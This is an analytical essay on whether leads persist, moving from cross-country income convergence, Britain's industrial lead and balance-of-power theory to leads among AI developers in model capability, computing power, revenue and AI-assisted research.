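Other critics accept the figures but doubt their importance. In 2020, Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou measured growth from a fixed starting point in 1960 and found no unconditional convergence over the whole period. Global Issues' *World Inequality Still Rising Despite Some Convergence* (2024) attributes the catch-up of 2004–2014 to high commodity prices and says it ended when those prices fell. However, Kremer and colleagues still find their trend when they exclude resource-rich countries. Pande and Enevoldsen's *Growing Pains* (2021) points out that inequality rose within countries while it fell between them.

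### Has catch-up stalled?

Much recent evidence suggests that the average poor country has stopped catching up, apparently since before the pandemic. A column carried by Today in the Markets reports that the spread of incomes across 204 countries stopped narrowing in the mid-2010s, and that a country's income had essentially no relationship to its growth between 2015 and 2022. The University of Manchester's Global Development Institute likewise finds that inequality between developing countries fell modestly from 1990 to about 2015 and has been stable since.

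The poorest countries did worse after 2019. According to the World Bank's *The post-pandemic recovery*, the gap in income per head between low-income countries and advanced economies widened by about 10% between 2019 and 2025, or roughly 1.6 points a year. In more than a quarter of developing economies, income per head in 2025 was still below its 2019 level. Business Times Uganda's *World Bank Warns Nearly Half of Developing Economies Are Falling Behind* describes a later assessment in which the World Bank treats the slowdown as structural.

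But these comparisons are a poor guide to the balance of economic power, because they mostly count each country once, so Togo matters as much as China. After adjusting for prices, China's income per head rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, according to a column on interest.co.nz. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its total price-adjusted output is about 1.4 times America's. At market exchange rates, which matter more for buying foreign goods, its output is about two thirds of America's.

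### How long fast growth lasts

Fast growth in one decade is a weak predictor of fast growth in the next. In *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between countries' growth rates in successive decades, as Patel and colleagues report. Education, investment and other national characteristics were far more persistent, so Easterly and his co-authors concluded that shocks explain much of the difference in countries' growth.

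With a correlation of 0.2 between growth rates in successive decades, a country that beats the average by three points a year in one decade can expect to beat it by 0.6 points in the next and 0.12 in the one after. The growth advantage fades, but the country remains about 45% larger relative to the average than when it started. Many such spurts can add up to great inequality. If countries began with equal incomes, and their ten-year growth rates varied independently with a standard deviation of 2.8 points a year, the standard deviation of log income after 120 years would be about 0.97, not far below the actual 1.17.

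Pritchett and Summers applied the finding to China and India in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). Episodes of growth above 6% a year had typically lasted about nine years and then ended in a sharp slowdown, often to near the world average. China's episode had already lasted more than three decades. Pritchett and Summers warned against forecasts that extended both countries' recent growth, and thought a sudden drop was especially likely in China because of its authoritarian government, corruption and state control of the economy.

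Twelve years later, they look partly right about China. Official growth has fallen gradually from around 10% a year in the 2000s to about 5%, but it has not fallen to the average. The rise in China's relative income between 2021 and 2026 implies that its income per head still grew about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than America's. India has so far avoided the slowdown they warned of. Its output has grown by roughly 6% a year since 2014 in the official figures, despite a severe recession in 2020. Two countries can't overturn a pattern found in more than a hundred, but these are the two most populous, so the pattern gives limited reassurance about the balance of power if it fails for them.

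Growth may also have become steadier in some places. Patel and colleagues found that growth in middle-income countries now persists more from year to year than growth in rich or poor ones. To explain this, they quote the economist Paul Krugman, who suggests that some countries acquire an unidentified ability to use the backlog of advanced technology. Once they do, they can grow quickly, and those that start later can grow faster still because the backlog is larger. Japan after the war grew faster than the countries that had caught up with Britain in the nineteenth century, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster than South Korea.

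### How technology spreads

Krugman's explanation relies on technology diffusion, the spread of methods and products from those who developed them to others. Followers have an advantage because copying is usually cheaper than inventing. Diffusion can keep raising incomes after a country has as much capital as it can use, unlike the fall in returns in Solow's model.

Diffusion can equalise growth rates and still leave a large gap in productivity. Suppose a follower adopts every method 50 years after the leader, so its productivity is what the leader's was 50 years earlier. If the leader improves by 0.2% a year, the follower has 90% of its productivity. If the leader improves by 2% a year, the follower eventually has only 37%, although by then both grow at 2%. The same delay therefore leaves a much larger gap when the leader improves faster. Something like this happened in the nineteenth century,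 when growth accelerated in the industrialising countries and the rest of the world took decades to adopt their methods.

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) tests how far the diffusion of technology explains the divergence of incomes. It uses records of 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in more than 130 countries over two centuries. For each technology and country, it estimates two quantities from the curve of use over time. The adoption lag is the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country, and a longer lag moves the curve to the right. The intensity of use is how much of the technology the country eventually employs relative to the size of its economy, and a lower intensity moves the curve down. For example, a country might install its first telephones soon after the United States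 but still have far fewer relative to its income a century later.

Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, whereas in the nineteenth century they took much longer. But the difference in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown. When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model, it produced a divergence in incomes much like the real one. Delays in adoption accounted for a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use accounted for the divergence in the twentieth.

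So a follower can know about a technology, and even own some of it, without catching up. Using it widely may take electricity, skilled workers, finance and customers who can afford the product. A shorter lag speeds catch-up only in countries that have these things, and even there a leader may be able to slow it by keeping its methods from spreading. These results also help to explain why fast catch-up has been common among countries that were already fairly well organised and rare among the poorest.

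### Falling export prices

Trade can keep countries' incomes from diverging even if they never copy one another's technology. Acemoglu and Ventura show this for a world of AK economies, in which output is proportional to capital, so returns do not fall as capital accumulates. Without trade, a country that saved more than the others would grow faster forever and eventually produce almost all of the world's output.

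In their model, each country makes its own range of goods, and producers everywhere use some of every country's goods. If one country saves more and doubles its income relative to the rest, it has more of the same goods to sell, and foreigners will buy the extra only at a lower price. Each unit of exports then pays for fewer imports. The country needs imports to build new machines, so the income from an existing machine pays for less new capital. The return on investment falls, which slows the country's growth. Other countries' goods become scarcer relative to the fast grower's, so their prices rise and producers there invest more.

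The strength of the effect depends on two numbers:

export price relative to import prices ∝ (range of goods / relative income)^(1 / (demand elasticity − 1))

return on investment ∝ (export price relative to import prices)^(exports as a share of output)

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which foreign purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Acemoglu and Ventura use 2.6, with exports at 30% of output. With these values, when a country's relative income doubles, its export prices fall by 35% relative to its import prices, and its return on investment falls by 12%. If the return was 10% a year, it drops to 8.8%, and the country's capital grows 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly.

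Eventually all countries grow at the same rate, and lasting advantages affect only how rich they are. With these numbers, a country whose policies make investment 10% more rewarding ends up about 66% richer than one that is otherwise identical. Countries approach their long-run relative incomes slowly, closing about 1.1% of the gap each year, so halving it takes just over 60 years. Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated a faster rate of 2%, so falling returns and the spread of technology could also contribute to convergence.

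Evidence for the price effect is suggestive but weak. Across countries, growth between 1965 and 1985 had no relationship to changes in export prices relative to import prices. The model could still be right, because a country may also grow by inventing better products, which raises the price of its exports. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore isolated the growth that countries got from starting out poor for their levels of schooling and health, which led them to accumulate capital quickly. Among 79 countries, each additional percentage point of such growth was associated with a fall of 0.6 points a year in relative export prices. The margin of error was wide, and without the oil exporters the result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Acemoglu and Ventura advise caution in interpreting it.

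The mechanism works only if countries trade, although in theory even a little trade eventually equalises growth rates. They must also sell goods that foreigners can't replace exactly. If every country sold identical wheat, one that doubled its harvest would barely affect the world price and could keep growing. A country's range of products must also not grow in proportion to its income. A country that doubled its output by making twice as many kinds of goods would not have to sell more of any of them, and so would not have to cut its prices.

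The condition on product range is the most doubtful. In 2005, David Hummels and Peter Klenow found that about 60% of larger economies' additional exports came from a wider range of goods, and that richer countries did not charge less for what they sold. Acemoglu and Ventura justify the condition with a version of the model in which every product needs a worker to run production, so the size of the workforce limits the range. An economy that could launch products without hiring anyone would escape that limit.

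Other assumptions can reverse the effect of trade. *Globalization, Returns to Accumulation and the World Distribution of Output* (Beaudry and Collard, 2005) models economies in which, once a firm has invested, its workers can bargain for part of the return. In this model, opening to trade widens the differences in output per worker between countries.

Acemoglu and Ventura also treat every country as small compared with the world. A country that already produced most of the world's output would sell mainly to itself, so weak foreign demand would do little to slow its growth. Trade would have to slow it by raising the prices of other countries' goods, and those prices would rise only if the leader still wanted to buy the goods.

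## Great powers: Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialised first, and for more than a century its manufacturing grew faster than the rest of the world's. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reprints his figures up to 1900:

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
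|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| *Britain's growth differential over the rest of the world since the previous date (points a year)* | | +1.7 | +2.9 | +0.9 | −1.3 | −2.8 |

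Between 1750 and 1880, British manufacturing grew an average of 2.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. That difference is hard to notice in any one year, but over 130 years it multiplied the ratio of British manufacturing to everyone else's by 15. If the difference in growth rates from 1800–1860 had continued, Britain would have made half of the world's manufactures by about 1909, but its share peaked at less than a quarter.

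Britain's lead in the whole economy was much smaller. Angus Maddison's standard long-run estimates of national output put Britain's share of the world total at about 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913. Britain's economy therefore grew about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world's until 1820, 1.2 points faster for the next 50 years, and slightly slower after that. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's figures before 1870 contain a good deal of guesswork. But if the true share in 1820 was between 4.5% and 6%, Britain's growth advantage from 1820 to 1870 was still only 0.9 to 1.5 points a year.

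These shares understate British power because they leave out the empire. India alone produced about 12% of world output in 1870. But even Britain and India together produced only about a fifth, so Britain at its peak was far from economically dominant.

### How the United States and Germany overtook Britain

American output was about a third of Britain's in 1820, drew level around 1870 and was 2.3 times as large by 1913. That is a differential of two points a year for 93 years, a larger one than Britain ever had over the rest of the world in total output. Germany gained more slowly and passed Britain only a few years before the First World War. Maddison's figures show where the differences came from:

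| Growth a year, 1870–1913 | Population | Output per head | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| United States | 2.1% | 1.8% | 3.9% |

Population growth accounts for about 60% of the American advantage after 1870 and nearly all of it before then. Broadberry and Fukao note in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World* that output per head was still higher in Britain than in the United States in 1870, but that the Americans were ahead by 1913. Germany's output per head was still about a quarter below Britain's in 1913, but Germany had 65 million people to Britain's 46 million.

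Followers also closed the gap in technology. In Bairoch's index of manufacturing per head, which Macmillan also reprints, Britain's level was 1.25 times Germany's in 1750, 4.3 times in 1860 and 1.35 times in 1913. The spread of technology that raised Germany's level did nothing comparable for India, whose level fell from 7 to 2 over the same period, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100.

British governments had tried to keep the technology at home. The law restricted the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843, but people evaded both restrictions. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left in 1789 and rebuilt its spinning machinery in Rhode Island from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in Belgium by about 1800, and by 1860 Belgium had the most manufacturing per head in mainland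 Europe, according to Bairoch's index. The bans may still have delayed Britain's rivals, since its lead grew fastest while they were at least partly in force and its main rivals gained most after their repeal. But railways, German unification and American tariffs came in the same decades, so the timing is only weak evidence that the bans helped.

British savers also invested heavily abroad, on average about 4–5% of national income a year between 1870 and 1914. Some historians argue that this deprived British industry of capital. If all that money had stayed at home and earned 5%, it would have added about 0.2 points a year to British growth, or less as returns fell, which is a tenth of the gap between American and British growth. The foreign investment didn't help Germany much either, because Germany received little of it and financed its factories mainly from its own savings.

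Of these forces, only the spread of technology and the flow of capital toward higher returns were mean-reverting. Population growth gave the United States an edge (δ) that persisted after it overtook Britain, so Britain's decline didn't restore a more even distribution. Because the new leader was bigger than the old one, the largest national share of world manufacturing rose from 23% in 1880 to 32% in 1913.

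### Theories of rise and decline

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that uneven growth keeps overturning international hierarchies. A rising state expands for as long as the benefits exceed the costs. Its methods then spread to rivals, defending its position becomes more expensive, and its own economy slows. Eventually the distribution of power no longer matches the distribution of territory and privileges, and a great war usually resolves the mismatch. Paul Kennedy made a similar argument about the years since 1500 in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). In his account, military power follows productive strength with a delay, and declining powers often worsen their decline by spending more on defence and less on investment.

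Britain fits the general pattern less well on military spending. It spent only around 3% of national income on defence in the decades before 1914, too little to explain much of its relative decline.

Both theories predict turnover, but not necessarily a balance. Gilpin thought that in every known civilisation one state had repeatedly unified the system under its empire.

Under A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, from his textbook *World Politics* (1958), peace is safest when one satisfied state is clearly the strongest, and a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with it. Germany caught up with Britain in total output around 1908, and the two were at war by 1914. But the United States had caught up with Britain around 1870, and no war between them followed. Organski's theory can explain this if the Americans were broadly satisfied with the international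 order. That is plausible, but the explanation then depends mostly on dissatisfaction, which is hard to measure before a war breaks out.

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will prevent any one state from becoming dominant. In Kenneth Waltz's version, the most influential, they do this by copying the leader's methods and allying against it. If they did so reliably, this would be the strongest mean-reverting force in international politics. European states formed coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, but never against industrial Britain, probably because a naval power with a small army threatened its neighbours less.

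### How often balances have held

Scholars built balance-of-power theory almost entirely on modern European history. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) and their contributors tested it on eight other cases, including the Assyrian empire, Persia and the Greek cities, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They counted a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours stayed outside its control, as Parthia stayed outside Rome's. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

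Eight cases can refute the claim that a balance always returns, but they can't show how often it does, because they aren't a random sample. The book's wider survey is better for that, since it covers more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the survey finds balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Most systems moved towards dominance by a single power, and Europe was the exception. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviewed four books on the subject and likewise concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics.

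Balancing often fails because every state benefits from it but would rather leave the effort to others. If one state has 40% of all resources and six others have 10% each, the six together outweigh the leader by three to two. If two of the six stay neutral, the sides are equal, and if those two join the leader for a share of the spoils, the leader's side is ahead by three to two. Kaufman and colleagues add that states are often unsure who the real threat is, and that powerful groups at home resist the reforms a state would need to copy.

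A coalition also doesn't by itself slow the leader's growth. If the leader in this example keeps growing one percentage point a year faster than the others, it passes half of the total in about 40 years, and after that even a coalition of all the others is weaker.

Conquest can widen a lead much faster than growth can. If a state can govern conquered land well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from it, each victory makes the next one easier, which means λ is positive. Europe escaped this pattern partly because its system of states kept expanding. Russia and later the United States joined from the edges and helped defeat would-be conquerors at the centre.

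History may be a poor guide to the odds today. In farming societies, wealth came mostly from land, which an army could seize. Scholars disagree about whether conquering an industrial economy is still profitable, and nuclear weapons have made the attempt far more dangerous.

### Qin's conquest of its rivals

Balancing failed most clearly in ancient China, where seven large states competed for more than two centuries. It worked at first. Wei was the strongest state in the fourth century BC until its neighbour Qi defeated it in two major battles. Qi then became the main threat, and in 284 BC a coalition of five states crushed it.

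One member of that coalition was Qin, a once relatively weak state on the western edge. From the 350s BC its minister Shang Yang had registered households for tax and conscription, rewarded soldiers with land and rank, and put appointed officials in charge of local districts. Qin also conquered the fertile Sichuan basin in 316 BC. By helping to break Qi, the other states had removed the only eastern rival that might have matched Qin. Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a general hazard, since trying to stop one would-be hegemon can clear the way for another.

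The other states did ally against Qin several times, and a coalition beat it as late as 247 BC. But the alliances kept breaking up. Qin offered separate deals to individual members, attacked its neighbours while befriending more distant states, and bribed officials to turn rulers against their best generals. In 260 BC it destroyed the main army of Zhao, its strongest remaining opponent. It conquered all six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the most distant, stood aside while the other five fell.

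No figures survive for the output of the seven states, so nobody can say how much of Qin's rise came from faster growth, better mobilisation or conquest. Qin's rise does show that more than two centuries of successful balancing do not guarantee that a balance will last. The Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years of its victory, and China later split into rival states for long periods, most notably after AD 220. The account from Oxford University Press is therefore too strong in claiming that the area never again relapsed into a struggle between several states. But new dynasties repeatedly reunited China, which no one has managed in Europe since Rome.

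### Why a declining state may fight

Uneven growth can also end a peace long before any country is close to dominance. War destroys resources, so there is always some division both sides would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* why they may fail to agree on it even when each knows exactly how strong the other is.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year. War permanently destroys a tenth of the benefits, and the winner takes the rest. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of 90, or 54 a year. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 this year. From next year, the rising state could expect 70% of 90, or 63 a year, by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, and the declining state keeps 37.

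| Declining state's choice | This year | Each later year | Total, if each year counts 5% less than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 54 | 54 | 1,080 |
| Wait (best case) | 100 | 37 | 803 |

Both states would do better with a permanent split of 58 to 42 than with a war. The rising state can expect only 36 a year from fighting today, so it would promise to accept 42 permanently. But next year it will be able to get 63, and no court or police force can hold it to the promise. The declining state therefore attacks while it still has the advantage.

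In general, if the states care enough about the future, the declining one fights when

shift in the chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

Here the left side is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and the right side is 0.1. The shift has to be quick as well as large. If power moves slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining state for each year's small loss, and the declining state can still fight the next year if the payments stop.

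Ordinary differences in growth rates are far too small to meet this condition. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined resources. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, that chance must shift by more than 11 percentage points in a year. For two equal states, this requires growth rates about 45 percentage points apart. America's faster growth shifted the American and British shares by at most half a percentage point a year. But a state's chance of winning can change much faster than its resources, for example if one side is about to acquire a decisive weapon.

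Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his research with Alexandre Debs, which reaches a similar conclusion. Large, rapid shifts in power mostly come from military investment and rarely from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters that investment and peace holds. War becomes possible when rivals can't be sure what the other side is building.

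In the First World War, Germany could be both the rising state in Organski's theory and the declining state in Powell's. Historians often name it as the challenger that had caught up with Britain, but in 1914 its generals worried more about Russia, whose railways and army were expanding quickly, and they expected to lose if they fought Russia a few years later. We can't tell from a single war whether Germany's rise relative to Britain or its decline relative to Russia mattered more.

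Peace can also break down without any shift in power, if keeping it costs too much. Suppose two equal states each receive 50 a year but must spend 10 on arms to deter the other. Peace is then worth 40 a year to each. A war that destroys a tenth of the total and leaves the winner with the rest and no need for an army is worth an expected 45 a year. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. A balance that both sides can keep only by arming heavily may therefore fail even if their economies grow at the same rate.

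## AI developers: how long leads have lasted

Leads among AI developers last months, compared with decades in British industry, so even a few years of data include many attempts to get far ahead of rivals. A developer can lead in the quality of its models, the computing power it controls or the revenue it earns. Only computing power and revenue are economic resources, but quality affects both, because customers pay more for better models and developers spend the income on more chips.

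### Who has had the best model

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's record of the leading models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. By 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record, the top score had changed hands nine times among three companies:

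| Company | Completed spells at the top | Longest spell | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 12 months | 86% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 12 weeks | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 days | 3% |

OpenAI's first lead was its longest, lasting nearly a year until Anthropic matched GPT-4. Since then, no company has led for much more than seven months. The number of lead changes overstates the real turnover, because many of the leads are smaller than the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus, for example, passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

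The lead has changed at least twice more since June 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 when it was released on 9 November. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

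The ranking of the top models also depends on the index. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but a competing index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them the same score.

To see how quickly the rest of the industry follows, take the level that GPT-5 reached in August 2025:

| Company | First model to score about 150 | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
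| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 6 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 8 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 11 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 |

Nine companies matched GPT-5 within a year, but by then the best score was 162. Followers can improve as fast as the leader and still stay behind, as can countries that adopt technology after a fixed delay.

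Some trailing developers have fallen further behind. Meta was 1 point behind the best model in July 2024, 12 points behind in April 2025 and 7 behind in August 2026. The French company Mistral was 5 points behind in February 2024 and 19 behind in April 2026.

### American and Chinese models

American companies have developed every record-setting model since 2023. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The newer scores allow a rough update. The last column below gives the age of the newest American record-setter that each Chinese model outscored:

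| Chinese model | Released | Points behind the best American model | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 | 5 |

The delay shows no clear trend. These figures also slightly understate China's lag, because they measure the gap on the day a strong Chinese model came out, when the gap was narrowest. The best American score then rose by more than 11 points between July and November, so a Chinese model would have needed a score of about 169 to stay within five points of it.

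News reports give a more dramatic picture of the AI gap between the US and China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

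These percentages come from different tests, and they can depend on where a scale starts. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was 3% below the best American score, but the same gap would have been 8% if Epoch had set every score 100 points lower. A delay in months doesn't depend on where the scale starts, and by that measure the gap looks steady rather than closing.

A similar delay separates closed models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. In this estimate, an open model has caught up if it is not significantly worse than the closed one. If it must score higher, the lag is six months.

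The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. On Epoch's index, however, it was nearly four points behind.

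### How followers catch up

Followers learn a lot from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Followers can also work out a method that the leader keeps secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained them. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which outscored one of those models, o1-mini. DeepSeek published the model and an account of its training, so the next followers had less to work out.

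Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines in 2025. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Inherent, a newer start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, says that its research agent, which runs on a small model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating scientific papers (SnipVote, *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic*, 2026). That is the company's own claim about one narrow task, but it suggests that a new entrant can compete with the leaders without matching their general models.

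A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Like other kinds of copying, this is a mean-reverting force. But it works only while outsiders have access to the leader's model, and leaders have begun to resist it. Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard against distillation, and the engineer Addy Osmani notes that Anthropic does not publish how the safeguard works, since that would help people get around it. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower's model learns mainly what the leader's can already do.

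Finally, investors fund several competing developers. Google has invested in Anthropic even though the two compete, and Microsoft and Nvidia have backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors who cannot tell which company will win have good reason to hold shares in more than one. If one company pulled clearly ahead, they would have less reason to fund the others, and that funding could shrink quickly.

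### Computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since that year, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That is a ratio of about seven to one. The shares are based on where the chips are, not who owns or rents them.

Given that ratio, China's purchases would take just over two years to reach today's American level if they grew about 2.5-fold a year, as new computing capacity worldwide has since 2024. China is therefore much further behind in computing power than in model quality.

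The gap between companies can be wider still. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Such a large advantage produces a lead of only a few months partly because each further gain in quality requires multiplying the computing power used, while followers save some of the cost by copying. Bloomberg Intelligence suggests that scarcity may also have pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently.

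Export controls leak, as Britain's bans on exporting machinery did. Chinese trade statistics show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, but Malaysia reported sending only $0.6 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the discrepancy is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled but doesn't prove it. The controls still probably help keep the gap open. The figures since 2022 are running totals, so they can't show whether the gap has widened recently, but there is little sign it is closing.

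### Revenue

Revenue is the most unequal of the three between the United States and China, and the least settled at the top. Stewart gives these annualised figures for the autumn of 2026:

| Company | AI revenue, annualised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
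| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much as the two American ones. Falling prices help explain why a short lag in quality can come with such a large gap in revenue. The cost of any given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, so a company seven months behind is selling something whose price has dropped by more than 75%. Many Chinese developers also let people download their models for free.

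Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI as the largest AI developer by revenue within a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion and Anthropic's about $9 billion. Since then, OpenAI's has doubled and Anthropic's has grown roughly sevenfold, a differential of about 170 percentage points a year, compared with two points for America over Britain in the nineteenth century. If that differential continued, Anthropic would have 99% of the two companies' combined revenue in about two and a half years.

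Such a difference in growth rates is unlikely to last because Anthropic started from a small share of the market, which is also why Tesla's growth did not last. But Anthropic's rise is good evidence against the idea that the biggest developer always extends its lead. Anthropic passed OpenAI in sales even though OpenAI started with more revenue, had more computing power and, for most of the period, had the top-scoring public model.

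The revenue gap between the two leaders closed and then reopened in the other direction. It is harder to judge whether the gap with China is widening, because there is only one set of figures. The two leaders' combined revenue has more than tripled since the end of 2025, so the Chinese companies would have had to grow just as fast to keep their tenth. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue still equals less than 0.1% of world output.

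### When AI does the research

Leads could start to compound if better models helped their developers build the next ones faster. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the company said that its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers did. But OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

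OpenAI's 18 November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If people must still do the hardest steps, those steps limit how much the whole process speeds up.

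Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But The News International reported that senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The effect may have grown since October, but the October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it came from measurements.

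*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. On eight open-ended research problems, each model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The paper compared how much computing power a model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

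The leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have not sped up and still double about every 15 months. The test also doesn't measure how well models choose which problem to work on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

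If AI is already speeding up research, the best scores should be rising faster. Up to June 2026, Epoch's trend was a steady 14 points a year, which implied a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range that reached about 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the record rose at about twice the earlier pace, but five months is too short to establish a new trend. Two companies reached the new level within about a week of each other, so any acceleration has not yet opened a gap between the leading companies.

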